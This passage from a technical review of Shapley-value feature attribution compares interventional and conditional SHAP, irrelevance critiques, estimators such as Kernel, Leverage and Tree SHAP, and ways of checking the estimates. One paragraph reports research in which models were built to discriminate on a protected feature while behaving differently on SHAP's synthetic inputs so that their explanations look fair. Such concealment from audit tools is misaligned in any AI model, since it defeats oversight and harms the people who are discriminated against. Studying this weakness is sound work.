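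Over all patients, the mean absolute conditional Shapley values are 0.58 for temperature and 0.32 for heart rate. If we add a term 0.3x₃ to the score, where x₃ has variance 1 and is independent of the other two features, its mean absolute Shapley value is 0.24 under either version. The conditional version therefore ranks heart rate, which the score does not use, above a feature that affects the score.

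This is consistent with the axiom that a player who never adds anything gets nothing, because the axiom applies to the value function v, not to the classifier f. Heart rate has no effect on f, but it changes the conditional v because it helps to predict the temperature. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) explain this in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, using a similar example with two binary features that are always equal.

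### Neither version removes a suppressor

Since the conditional version takes account of correlations, one might hope that it would give zero to a suppressor variable. Wilming and colleagues worked out both versions for their two-feature example, in which x₂ is unrelated to the label but shares noise with x₁. With w₁ and w₂ as the optimal weights, the interventional values are simply

φ₁ = w₁x₁,  φ₂ = w₂x₂.

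The conditional values are

φ₁ = w₁x₁ − ½w₁c²h(x₁) + ½w₂x₂

φ₂ = ½w₁c²h(x₁) + ½w₂x₂,

where c is the correlation between the noise terms and h(x₁) is the expected noise in x₁ given its value.

With the numbers used earlier, an input of (1, 1) has interventional values of 0.70 and −0.71. For this input, h(1) is about 0.15, and the conditional values are 0.31 and −0.32. The suppressor's conditional value is roughly half the size of its interventional value, but still slightly larger in size than the informative feature's. Unlike the interventional value, it also depends on x₁, so the suppressor generally gets a non-zero value even when x₂ is exactly average.

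The conditional Shapley value can be nonzero for x₂, even though x₂ is unrelated to the label, because it averages over the order in which features are added. If x₂ comes first, it leaves the conditional expected score unchanged, because its direct effect on the score exactly cancels the effect of what it implies about x₁. If x₂ comes second, it helps separate signal from noise in x₁ and so changes the score. Getting zero for every feature unrelated to the label therefore requires a measure of association, such as the activation pattern, rather than the conditional Shapley value.

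### The causal argument for the interventional version

Janzing and colleagues argue that an explanation of a classifier should describe what happens when its inputs change. An infection may raise both temperature and heart rate, so observing a fast heart rate makes a fever more likely. But entering a faster heart rate into the classifier doesn't change the temperature input. The conditional version mixes up observing a heart rate with changing the input, because it credits heart rate with the effect of the fever that usually accompanies it.

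To make the argument precise, they distinguish a patient's true features from the numbers entered into the classifier. The entered numbers cause the output, however the true features affect one another. If we set the inputs in S to chosen values and leave the remaining inputs R alone, R keeps its usual joint distribution. The expected output is then E[f(x_S, X_R)], which is the interventional value function. We can compute it without knowing whether fever speeds up the heart or the reverse.

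Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional expectation but approximated it with the interventional one, because the conditional expectation is hard to compute. Janzing and colleagues think the definition is wrong and the approximation is the right quantity, so they warn against trying to "improve" SHAP by estimating the conditional expectation more accurately.

### Inputs that no patient could have

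The main argument against the interventional version is that it combines feature values that never occur together. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland (2021), writing about risk management, preferred the conditional version for this reason. In their view, evaluating a model on such combinations can give highly correlated features implausibly large attributions.

In the example of the two thermometers that always agree, weights of 10 and −8.5 give every real patient the same score as weights of 1.5 and 0. For a patient whose temperature is 2 °C above average, the interventional values under the first set of weights are 20 and −17, although the temperature raises the score by only 3. The conditional values are 1.5 for each thermometer. The large interventional values correctly indicate that a fault in one thermometer would change the score a lot, but they are a poor explanation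 of why this patient's score is 3 higher than average.

Non-linear models have a further problem, because the training data does not determine how they behave on impossible inputs. Kumar and colleagues describe a model whose third feature is the product of the first two. Keeping the first two and drawing the third from other cases almost always breaks this relationship, so the attributions depend on how the model extrapolates.

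This also makes deliberate deception possible. Kumar and colleagues cite 2020 work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminated on a protected feature for realistic inputs but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that SHAP generates. SHAP's explanations then made the models look fair.

The conditional version is difficult to use in practice because it needs a separate conditional distribution for each of the 2ⁿ sets S of n features. Chen and colleagues note that Aas and colleagues sampled the absent features from a normal distribution, from a Gaussian copula (which models the correlations separately from each feature's own distribution) or from the data directly. If such a model of the features is wrong, the attributions will be wrong too, even if the classifier is simple and fully known. Sarpong and Commey mention a compromise that computes the interventional quantity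 but allows only realistic combinations of values.

### Choosing by purpose

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between the two versions should depend on what the attribution is for, because the interventional one is "true to the model" and the conditional one is "true to the data". They give an example of each.

The first example concerns loan applicants who want to know what to change to reduce their predicted risk of default. The researchers trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's features by interventional and by conditional Shapley values. They then changed as many as ten features to their average values, in order of rank, and recorded the predicted log-odds of default. The log-odds fell far more with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one.

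That result follows almost directly from the algebra. For a linear model, the interventional value of feature j is wⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ), where μⱼ is the feature's mean. This is exactly how much the log-odds fall when the feature is set to its mean, so no other ranking could do better on this test. The example still fairly illustrates the purpose, but real applicants may not be able to change one feature without affecting others.

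For the second example, the researchers used real measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, and fitted a lasso model. The goal was to find the 40 genes, not to explain the model. The conditional ranking found more of the true genes at each position in the list. The lasso tends to pick one gene from a correlated group, and the conditional version gives some of that gene's credit to the others.

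But one can also share credit among correlated features when fitting the model. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with an elastic net, which combines the L1 and L2 penalties and so spreads weight over correlated genes. Interventional attributions for this model reflected the correlations better than those for the lasso. For discovery, changing the model may therefore be simpler than estimating conditional distributions.

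The conditional version may also help to detect proxies for a feature that was deliberately left out. Using survey data on 25,535 people, Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, so its interventional value was zero, but its conditional value was not, because body mass index is correlated with features that the model used. If the omitted feature were ethnicity, a non-zero value could reveal indirect discrimination. It would not establish how the model discriminates, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that simple correlations can also identify proxies.

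Adding body mass index to the list also reduced the relative importance of the other features, although the model was the same. A conditional ranking is therefore hard to interpret without the full list of features. Chen and colleagues recommend the interventional version for most uses of explanations, where the aim is to understand the model itself.

### A Boolean classifier with an irrelevant feature on top

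João Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang have a more basic objection, which applies even when the interventional and conditional versions coincide. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing those features at their current values guarantees the predicted class, whatever values the others take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed, and irrelevant otherwise.

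Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, give an example with four binary features. The classifier outputs 1 if x₁ = 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1. For the input (0, 0, 0, 0) it outputs 0. Fixing x₂, x₃ and x₄ at 0 guarantees this output, and all three must be fixed to guarantee it, so x₁ is irrelevant.

The Shapley calculation treats all 16 inputs as equally likely. This makes the features independent, so the interventional and conditional versions give the same values. Three of the 16 inputs have output 1, so the average output is 3/16. Learning that x₁ = 0 raises the expected output to 3/8. Averaging over all orders of revealing the features gives x₁ a value of 0.172 and each of the other three −0.120, so x₁ has the largest Shapley value even though it is irrelevant.

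Marques-Silva and Huang then checked all 65,534 non-constant Boolean functions of four variables. In 62% of them, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. That figure exaggerates how common the problem is, because a function counts even if only one of its 16 inputs is affected. The problem occurred for 105,184 of about 1.05 million inputs, or roughly 10%. An irrelevant feature ranked first for only 0.16% of inputs.

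The problem also occurs outside artificial functions. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, examined two published decision trees and found an irrelevant feature ranked above a relevant one for 19.7% of possible inputs to one tree and 16.8% to the other. These percentages treat all inputs as equally likely, so they do not measure how often the problem would occur with real patients.

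### Whether irrelevance is the right test

Huang and Marques-Silva also respond to criticisms of their earlier reports. To the suggestion that other definitions of the Shapley value might avoid the problem, they reply that their initial experiments with single references found even more cases. To the complaint that their counterexamples are too artificial, they reply that one counterexample is enough to refute a theory. Another criticism is that Shapley values and relevance might measure different things. They maintain that an irrelevant feature should have no importance, because its value cannot matter for either keeping or changing the prediction.

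The third criticism seems the strongest, as one of their own trees illustrates. The tree classifies patients using nine features, one of which is petechiae, small spots on the skin. Having these spots guarantees class 1. One patient without them is still in class 1 because of other features, so the absence of spots is irrelevant. Its Shapley value is −0.14, larger in magnitude than the 0.04 for vomiting, which is relevant. But the negative value makes sense, because the absence of spots makes class 1 less likely when the other features are unknown. A doctor might well want to know about evidence against the prediction.

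Ordinary linear contributions fail the same test. Suppose the log-odds of infection are

5 × fever + 1 × cough + 2 × raised white cell count − 5.5,

where each feature is 0 or 1 and each value is equally common. A patient with fever and cough but a normal white cell count has log-odds of 0.5, so the classifier predicts infection. Fever and cough together guarantee that prediction, which makes the white cell count irrelevant. Yet its contribution is 2 × (0 − 0.5) = −1, twice the size of cough's 0.5. Few people would call this misleading, since the normal count really did lower the score.

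*Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2025) gives a later example that is harder to defend. A small regression tree with two binary features outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it outputs −0.5 if x₂ = 0 and 1.5 if x₂ = 1. For the input (1, 1), x₁ alone fixes the output, but its Shapley value is 0, while x₂ gets 0.25. Learning x₁ first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, and learning it second lowers it from 1.25 to 1. The two effects cancel, so a reader who saw only the average would conclude that x₁ did not matter.

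### Replacement value functions

Létoffé and colleagues conclude that the value function causes the problem, not the Shapley formula. One of their replacements sets v(S) to 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. They prove that a feature's Shapley value is then zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. In the four-feature example, x₁ gets 0 and each of the others gets 1/3.

These values always add up to 1, so they no longer divide the score. They are also never negative, so they cannot identify evidence against the prediction. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing them is NP-hard even for some classifiers whose ordinary Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time.

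A replacement that needs less computation sets v(S) to the probability that the predicted class stays the same when the features in S are fixed. The researchers implemented it by giving the SHAP software a function that outputs 1 for inputs with the same predicted class and 0 for the rest. On six small decision trees from their earlier work, standard SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 of 112 inputs, and the modified version never did.

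But this version comes with no guarantee. If a classifier outputs only 0 or 1, the new function is either the classifier itself or the classifier with 0 and 1 swapped. For the four-feature example, the exact values would change sign, and x₁ would still rank first. The modified version is therefore most useful when a tree's classes have arbitrary numerical codes, because it removes their influence.

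### Whether the choice matters to the people who use explanations

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, April 2026) tested eight formulations with 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts. The participants completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets on maternal health, credit, income and card fraud. Each case came with a score from either a logistic regression or an ensemble of decision trees. Most cases also had a chart of the four largest Shapley values, while some had no explanation, for comparison. The layout stayed the same throughout. Participants decided whether the case was risky, rated their confidence and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing.

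The table gives the results as odds ratios. For correct decisions and confidence, a ratio of 1 means the same odds as with no explanation. For clarity, 1 means the average over all the explanations.

| What replaces an absent feature | Correct decision | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| The feature's mean | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Uniform random values | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
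| Values from random cases (interventional) | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| As above, but drawing each feature separately | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Values given the known features (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Values from an altered case with a target score | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Values from cases with scores in a chosen range | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

No formulation reliably improved accuracy, but several made people more confident. The conditional version raised confidence most while leaving accuracy unchanged. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues regard this as a risk of automation bias, or excessive trust in a machine's output. Drawing each absent feature separately produced the clearest explanations, although it ignores even more correlations than the interventional version, which can make the replacement values less realistic.

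The accuracy results are too imprecise to rule out moderate effects. For the interventional version, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.53 to 1.09, so these explanations may have made decisions considerably worse or slightly better.

The comparison also depends on how accurately the researchers computed Shapley values under each definition. To produce explanations quickly, they trained neural networks to predict the values. These networks identified the same top feature as a slower, more accurate calculation 80% of the time under the interventional definition but only 63% under the conditional one. Some of the difference between the two sets of results may therefore come from approximation errors, although the researchers attribute it to the definitions.

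The participants were deciding individual cases and could look at the raw data as well as the explanation. For an auditor checking whether a classifier uses a forbidden feature, however, the choice can reverse the answer, because the conditional version may give substantial credit to a feature that the classifier ignores.

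## Estimating Shapley values and checking the estimates

The Shapley formula uses the value v(S) of every coalition S, or set of known features. Each feature is either in the coalition or not, so n features form 2ⁿ coalitions. Ten features form 1,024, few enough to evaluate with most classifiers, but 30 features form more than a billion. The interventional value function multiplies the number of classifier evaluations, because each v(S) is an average over many replacement patients.

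No known method computes exact Shapley values quickly for every classifier. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) note in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that the general problem is NP-hard. In practice, people either evaluate a random sample of coalitions, which works for any classifier but gives a slightly different answer each time, or use an algorithm designed for one type of model.

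### Permutation sampling

Permutation sampling starts from the reference and switches the features to the patient's values one at a time in a random order, recording how much each switch changes the score. A feature's estimated Shapley value is its average change over many such orders. With n features, one order takes n + 1 evaluations and gives one change for every feature. Sampling each feature separately takes about twice as many, because every change needs its own evaluations before and after the switch.

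In the earlier example, the three men gave 5, 4 and 0 correct answers, and their profit equals the highest of these numbers. A adds 5 in half of the orders and 1 in the other half. These amounts have a standard deviation of 2, so the standard error of A's estimate after m random orders is 2/√m. It is 0.2 after 100 orders and 0.1 after 400.

The ranking is less reliable than this suggests, because B adds nothing whenever A adds a lot. The true Shapley values are 3 for A and 2 for B, but when they are estimated from 16 random orders, B's estimate is higher than A's about 10% of the time and equal to it another 12%.

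A simple improvement is to follow each order with its reverse. If A comes before B in one, he comes after B in the other, so a single pair of orders gives exactly 3, 2 and 0. Pairing is exact here because the only interaction in the profit is between two players. With interactions among more players, some error remains.

### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, estimates all the Shapley values together by fitting a linear model to the scores of different coalitions. LIME does something similar, but Kernel SHAP weights the coalitions so that the fitted coefficients are the Shapley values. A coalition of s features out of n gets the weight

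(n − 1) / (C(n, s) × s × (n − s)),

where C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. For four features this gives:

| Features in the coalition | Number of coalitions | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 / (4 × 1 × 3) = 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 / (6 × 2 × 2) = 0.125 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 / (4 × 3 × 1) = 0.25 | 1 |

For the empty and full coalitions the formula divides by zero, so their weights are infinite. Any error on them would make the total error infinite, so the linear model has to match both exactly:

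φ₀ = v(no features),  φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₙ = v(all features).

Software therefore treats these two equations as constraints. The first fixes φ₀, and the second determines the last attribution once the others are known. This leaves an ordinary weighted regression with n − 1 unknowns.

The example of the three men's profit is small enough to solve by hand. With three players, the six remaining coalitions each have weight 1/3. Let a, b and c be the three shares, which must add up to 5. A alone earns 5, so the error for that coalition is a − 5. B and C together earn 4, so their error is b + c − 4, which equals 1 − a because the shares add up to 5. The sum of these two squared errors is smallest at a = 3. The same steps give b = 2 and c = 0, and these three shares are the Shapley values.

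Fitting all the coalitions gives the exact Shapley values but saves no work, so Kernel SHAP fits a random sample of them. Lundberg and Lee tested this on two decision trees, one using all of its 10 features and one using 3 of 100. Kernel SHAP reached similar accuracy with fewer model evaluations than sampling each feature separately, particularly with a lasso penalty on the regression. The penalty reduces random variation but adds some bias, so it is worth reporting whether it was used.

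### Why it helps to evaluate coalitions in pairs

Whenever the SHAP software samples a coalition, it also evaluates the complement, which contains all the other features. In experiments by Musco and Witter (*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, 2024), this pairing cut the squared error of their version of Kernel SHAP by a factor of about four or more.

*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) explains why. Any value function v is the sum of an odd part, (v(S) − v(S′))/2, and an even part, (v(S) + v(S′))/2, where S′ is the complement of the coalition S. The even part has the same value for a coalition and its complement, so a feature that adds some amount to it in one order subtracts the same amount in the reverse order. The even part's Shapley values are therefore all zero, and it contributes only noise in a random sample. Evaluating both a coalition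 and its complement makes it possible to remove that noise exactly.

Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, proved the related result that paired Kernel SHAP gives the same estimates as a larger regression that includes every two-feature interaction, provided there are enough samples to fit the larger one. Adding three-feature interactions improved accuracy further on several datasets with few features. But the regression then has 469 coefficients for 14 features and more than 170,000 for 101, and it needs at least as many evaluations as coefficients. For 60 features or more, they could include only some of these interactions, and the gains were modest. *ShapleyOG* (2026) also models only the odd part, but chooses each new pair of coalitions based on the earlier ones.

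For models with hundreds of features, sampling each feature separately can be better because the software can stop sampling features whose effect barely varies. Chen and colleagues compared methods on ensembles of decision trees. Paired Kernel SHAP converged fastest with 10 and 79 features, but methods that adapted the number of evaluations for each feature did better with 280.

### Leverage-score sampling and tree-based corrections

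Kernel SHAP usually draws coalitions with probabilities proportional to their weights. With 20 features, it draws coalitions of one feature about five times as often as coalitions of ten. Musco and Witter's method, Leverage SHAP, draws coalitions of every size equally often and adjusts the regression weights to compensate. It is named after the leverage score, which measures how much a single row can influence a regression.

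The Leverage SHAP paper compared the methods on eight datasets with 10 model evaluations per feature, using tree ensembles whose exact Shapley values could be computed. The error measure was the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared true values. On the hardest dataset, the mean error was 0.118 for basic Kernel SHAP, 0.023 for the SHAP library's improved version and 0.014 for Leverage SHAP. Taking square roots gives errors of about 34%, 15% and 12% of the size of the attributions. Across all eight datasets, Leverage SHAP had about half the squared error of the library version, so its errors were about 30% smaller.

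Musco and Witter also proved that on the order of n log n evaluations are enough for a good fit, although the remaining error depends on how close the value function is to linear. *Adalina* (2026) derives worst-case bounds for an unbiased variant of Kernel SHAP that grow at the same rate with either sampling method. The evidence in favor of leverage scores is therefore mainly experimental.

Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, went further with a method called Tree MSR. It fits an ensemble of decision trees to the sampled coalition values and computes the trees' Shapley values exactly. It then estimates the Shapley values of what the trees got wrong, using coalitions held out from the fit, and adds them as a correction. With 40 evaluations per feature, the mean errors over eight datasets were:

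| Method | Relative squared error | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.00148 | 3.8% |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.00088 | 3.0% |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.00046 | 2.1% |
| Tree MSR | 0.00014 | 1.2% |

Tree MSR probably had an advantage on the four larger datasets, where the model being explained was itself a random forest. But it also did well on some neural networks, with an error 31 times lower than Leverage SHAP's on an income dataset. It did worse than Kernel SHAP with few evaluations, because the trees had too little data to learn from.

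### Tree SHAP

For decision trees and ensembles of them, Tree SHAP avoids sampling coalitions altogether. It has two versions, which use different value functions.

The interventional version computes exact interventional Shapley values for a given set of references. Suppose a tree gives a score of 0 to patients with a temperature of 38 °C or lower. Above 38 °C, it gives 3 to those who have coughed for more than three days and 1 to the rest. The patient has a temperature of 39 °C and a four-day cough, and the reference has a temperature of 37 °C and no cough.

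We can treat each leaf as a separate game. An input reaches the leaf with score 3 only if both features have the patient's values, so they share its score equally, 1.5 each. An input reaches the leaf with score 1 only if temperature has the patient's value and cough has the reference's. Temperature gets 0.5 for making this leaf reachable, and cough gets −0.5 for making it unreachable. The totals are 2 for temperature and 1 for cough, which add up to the patient's score of 3.

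Computing time grows in proportion to the size of the tree and the number of references. For an ensemble, the attributions are the sum of those for each tree. They explain the trees' summed output, which for boosted trees is usually the log-odds, not the probability.

The path-dependent version needs no references. At a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that took it. Suppose 30% of the training patients were above 38 °C, and 60% of those had coughed for more than three days. The attributions are then 1.82 for temperature and 0.52 for cough. They add up to 2.34, the difference between 3 and the average score of 0.66.

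This version of Tree SHAP is meant to approximate conditional Shapley values, but it can miss correlations. In real patients, a long cough may make a fever more likely, but when only the cough is known, the algorithm still sends 30% of the weight down the fever branch because the tree splits on temperature first. A feature that the tree never uses always gets a value of zero, although its true conditional Shapley value can be nonzero. Anyone reporting Tree SHAP values should therefore name the version.

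### DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP

DeepLIFT explains a neural network's score by comparing the network's activity for the patient with its activity for a reference. For each unit, it divides the change in output by the change in input to get a multiplier. It then works back from the score to each feature, taking the product of the multipliers along each path and adding up these products, much as one computes a gradient. The feature's attribution is this total multiplied by the feature's difference from the reference.

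Deep SHAP, also from Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper, derives the multipliers from the Shapley values of parts of the network small enough to solve exactly, such as a single unit or a step that takes a maximum. The original version used the average input as its reference, and a later one averages over many references. Joining the parts treats the network as linear between them, and using the average input as the reference also assumes that the features are independent.

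Suppose a network has the score max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2), the input is (2, 1) and the reference is (0, 0). Between the reference and the input, the sum x₁ + x₂ − 2 rises by 3, from −2 to 1, and the score rises by 1, so the multiplier is 1/3. Both DeepLIFT's basic rule and Deep SHAP multiply each feature's change by 1/3, which gives x₁ an attribution of 2/3 and x₂ one of 1/3. But neither feature raises the score without the other, so their true Shapley values are 1/2 each.

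Deep SHAP's attributions still add up to the change in the score, and running the method again gives the same numbers. The error comes from the approximation, so more references wouldn't remove it. Deep SHAP is fast enough to explain many predictions, but it makes sense to first compare its attributions for a few of them with estimates from permutation sampling.

### Choosing the background sample, coalitions and groups

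The interventional value function takes values for absent features from a set of cases called the background sample. With 1,000 coalitions and 100 background patients, explaining one prediction takes 100,000 model evaluations. Chen and colleagues consider random selection safe for a large background sample and suggest clustering for a small one, so that it covers the data better. But if each cluster is represented by its average, some averages may describe patients who could not exist.

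A small background sample introduces an error that using more coalitions does not reduce. The linear infection classifier had a weight of 1.5 on temperature, which had a standard deviation of 0.8 °C. The average temperature of 100 random patients has a standard error of 0.08 °C, so using them as the background typically shifts temperature's attribution by about 0.12, in the same direction for everyone.

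The background also determines what a prediction is compared with. If it contains only older men, the Shapley values explain why an older man's predicted risk differs from the average for older men, which may be more useful to his doctor than a comparison with all patients.

If it is feasible to evaluate all 2ⁿ coalitions, there is no reason to sample. Otherwise, one can start with a few dozen samples per feature and double the number until the top of the ranking stops changing. Published figures such as 10 or 40 samples per feature are only starting points, because strong interactions between features require more.

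Grouping features reduces the number of players. Putting 47 features into 10 groups cuts the number of coalitions from about 140 trillion to 1,024. Natural groups include the columns that encode one category, the pixels of an image patch, and highly correlated measurements.

A group's Shapley value is not generally the sum of its members' values, so grouping features also changes the quantity we estimate. In the sickness example, duplicating the thermometer changed cough's Shapley value from 1 to −1/3. Treating the two thermometers as one feature changes it back to 1.

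### Checking the estimates

Completeness is the easiest property to check, but it is a weak test of whether the estimates are accurate. In permutation sampling, the changes along each order always add up to the full change in score, and Kernel SHAP imposes completeness as a constraint. Both methods therefore pass even with far too few sampled coalitions. A failure usually comes from a mistake in the set-up, such as comparing attributions of log-odds with a difference in probabilities.

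The check is more informative for methods that estimate each feature separately, because their estimates are not guaranteed to add up to the correct total. Chen and colleagues recommend dividing any gap equally among the features, which never increases the overall error.

Repeated runs with different random seeds do measure sampling error. Each run should draw new background samples as well as new coalitions, or the results will not reflect the shift in temperature's attribution described above. One can then report the standard deviation of each attribution and how often any two features swap ranks. Chen and colleagues point out that existing stopping rules use only the standard deviations, so a run can stop while the ranking is still uncertain. They suggest sampling until further samples are very unlikely to change the ranking.

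If repeated runs take too much computation, the bootstrap can estimate the error from one run by resampling its coalitions. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement* (Aanes, 2026) adapts the bootstrap to Kernel SHAP runs that never draw the same coalition twice. The error in these runs is smaller than ordinary formulas give, because a run that has used every coalition has no sampling error.

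Shapley estimates can be checked on a linear model, where the exact value for feature j is wⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ) and μⱼ is the feature's mean in the background sample. Balfaqih and Arief used this check in their freight study. For logistic regression, the score must be the log-odds, because the probability is not linear in the features.

Permutation sampling and Kernel SHAP should both match the formula for a linear model to within rounding error, provided that permutation sampling uses the whole background sample at every step and Kernel SHAP has enough coalitions to determine the coefficients. If they don't, there may be an error such as misordered columns or means from the wrong dataset. Passing this test doesn't show that the same number of coalitions is enough for a non-linear model. To check that, one can compare the estimates with exact values, either from Tree SHAP or from evaluating every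 coalition on a small model.

### SHAP compared with nuSHAP

Two tools can also disagree because they estimate different quantities. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) compared the SHAP software with their own tool, nuSHAP, following the experimental design of *The Explanation Game* (2025). SHAP used the interventional value function, while nuSHAP used the replacement described earlier, in which v(S) is 1 if S guarantees the predicted class and 0 otherwise. nuSHAP tested this guarantee only on the inputs that SHAP had generated and estimated the Shapley values by permutation sampling.

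The researchers explained 50 test cases from each of ten tabular datasets and 20 images of handwritten digits. They compared the rankings of the top five features by rank-biased overlap, with a persistence of 0.5. This puts half of the weight on the top feature, and identical top fives score 0.97 if there is no closing term.

| Classifier | How SHAP computed its values | Datasets | Mean overlap |
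|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | From all coalitions | 2 | 0.31–0.53 |
| Decision tree | From all coalitions | 2 | 0.69–0.84 |
| Nearest neighbours | By sampling | 3 | 0.19–0.42 |
| Boosted trees | By sampling | 3 | 0.05–0.43 |
| Neural network (digits) | By sampling | 1 | 0.00 |

The ranges cover the different datasets and rankings by both signed and absolute SHAP values. Létoffé and colleagues' conclusion that there is essentially no correlation between the two tools is too strong for the decision trees, where an average of 0.84 on one dataset means the tools agreed on the top feature in at least 80% of cases. The result for the digits is also less surprising than it looks, because each image has 784 pixels and neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so two reasonable top-five lists could easily share no pixels.

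SHAP used every coalition for logistic regression, so sampling of coalitions in SHAP cannot explain the low overlap there. The different value functions are probably the main cause, although nuSHAP's estimates had some sampling error. In an earlier example, Létoffé and colleagues avoided sampling error by computing exact Shapley values for a small decision tree. They used the standard value function and one that records only whether the predicted class stays the same. The first feature ranked last under the standard function and first under the other.

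For the other three classifier types, both tools relied on sampling, so the table doesn't show how much of the gap is estimation error. Running each tool twice with different seeds would give an estimate of that error, because two runs of the same tool estimate the same values and can differ only through sampling.

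## When rankings from one model agree with linear weights, and what makes them diverge

Two attribution methods can rank the features of the same model differently even when neither has any estimation error. The reasons are easiest to see on a linear model, where every method has an exact formula.

### Gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP on a linear model

Let the score be f(x) = w·x + b. Its gradient is w at every point on the line from a reference x′ to the input x, as it is everywhere else, so Integrated Gradients gives feature j the attribution wⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ).

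For interventional SHAP, adding feature j to a coalition replaces its average value μⱼ with the patient's value xⱼ. This changes a linear score by wⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ), whichever other features are already present. Every order of adding the features gives the same change, which explains the formula that the earlier sections used:

φⱼ = wⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ).

Lundberg and Lee call this Linear SHAP and credit the formula to Štrumbelj and Kononenko. They define SHAP with conditional expectations, so their derivation assumes independent features. The interventional version doesn't require that assumption, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the features are correlated.

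Their printed result has a mistake in the constant φ₀, the score with no features known. They give φ₀ = b, but the average score is

φ₀ = b + w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + … .

Suppose the log-odds are 1.5 × temperature − 58 and the average temperature is 37 °C. A patient at 39 °C has log-odds of 0.5 and an attribution of 3. The explanation adds up to −55 with the printed constant of −58, and to 0.5 with the correct constant of −2.5. The two constants are equal if every feature has a mean of zero, so the mistake has no effect on standardised data.

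Wilming and colleagues' formula for Integrated Gradients in their two-feature suppressor example is also wrong. For the informative feature they give ½w₁(x₁² − x′₁²), but their own definition of the method leads to w₁(x₁ − x′₁). The printed version comes from integrating w₁x₁ instead of its slope. With a reference of zero and x₁ = −2, it gives an attribution of +1.41, although this value of x₁ lowers the score by 1.41. Their conclusion still holds after the correction, because the suppressor gets a non-zero attribution whenever its value differs from the reference.

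Under these formulas, a single patient's attributions can rank features differently from the weights. The linear infection classifier has weights of 1.5 per degree and 0.1 per day of cough. A patient whose temperature is 0.4 °C above average and whose cough has lasted 15 days longer than average gets 0.6 for temperature and 1.5 for cough. Cough ranks first because this patient's temperature is only slightly above average, even though temperature has the larger weight, both raw and standardised.

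### Weight times spread

Averaging the absolute SHAP values of a linear model over a dataset gives

mean |φⱼ| = |wⱼ| × mean |xⱼ − μⱼ|.

For a linear model, global SHAP importance is the absolute weight times the feature's spread, while the gradient ranks features by absolute weight alone. In the suppressor example, the weights are 0.70 for the informative feature x₁ and −0.71 for x₂, which is unrelated to the label but helps to cancel noise in x₁. The mean absolute values of x₁ and x₂ are 1.12 and 0.56, so their mean absolute SHAP values are about 0.79 and 0.40. The gradient therefore ranks x₂ first and SHAP ranks x₁ first, even though both are computed exactly on the same linear model.

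Standardised weights also multiply each weight by a measure of the feature's spread, so they usually give the same ranking as SHAP. The rankings can differ because standardised weights use the standard deviation, while SHAP uses the mean absolute deviation. The mean absolute deviation is 0.80 times the standard deviation for a normally distributed feature, but only 0.20 times for a yes/no feature that is present in 1% of patients.

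The rare immune deficiency described earlier had a weight of 3 and a standardised weight of 0.30, well above the 0.10 for heart rate. Its mean absolute SHAP value is 0.06, while that of heart rate is 0.08 if heart rates are normally distributed, so the two measures rank these features in opposite orders for the same model. Using the root mean square of the SHAP values instead gives importances that match the standardised weights of a linear model exactly, because it equals |wⱼ| times the feature's standard deviation.

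### A curve applied to a linear score

A logistic regression predicts the probability f(x) = g(w·x), where g is an increasing non-linear function. The gradient of f is g′(w·x) × w, the weight vector multiplied by a positive number. The gradient therefore ranks the features in the same order as w at every input, and so does its average over patients, signed or absolute.

Integrated Gradients behaves similarly. Along the line from the reference to the input, the slope for each feature is wⱼ times the same value of g′. If s and s′ are the values of w·x at the input and the reference, the attribution is

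wⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × (g(s) − g(s′)) / (s − s′).

The last factor is the same for every feature, so explaining the probability ranks one patient's features exactly as explaining the log-odds does.

Shapley values preserve rankings less reliably. With a single reference x′, they keep the signed order of the contributions wⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ), because for any two features, adding the one with the larger contribution to a coalition gives at least as high a score as adding the other. Averaging over many references can change that order.

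### Stein's lemma and the average gradient

Most non-linear classifiers are more complex than a curve applied to a linear score, but their average gradient still has an exact relationship with linear weights if the features are normally distributed.

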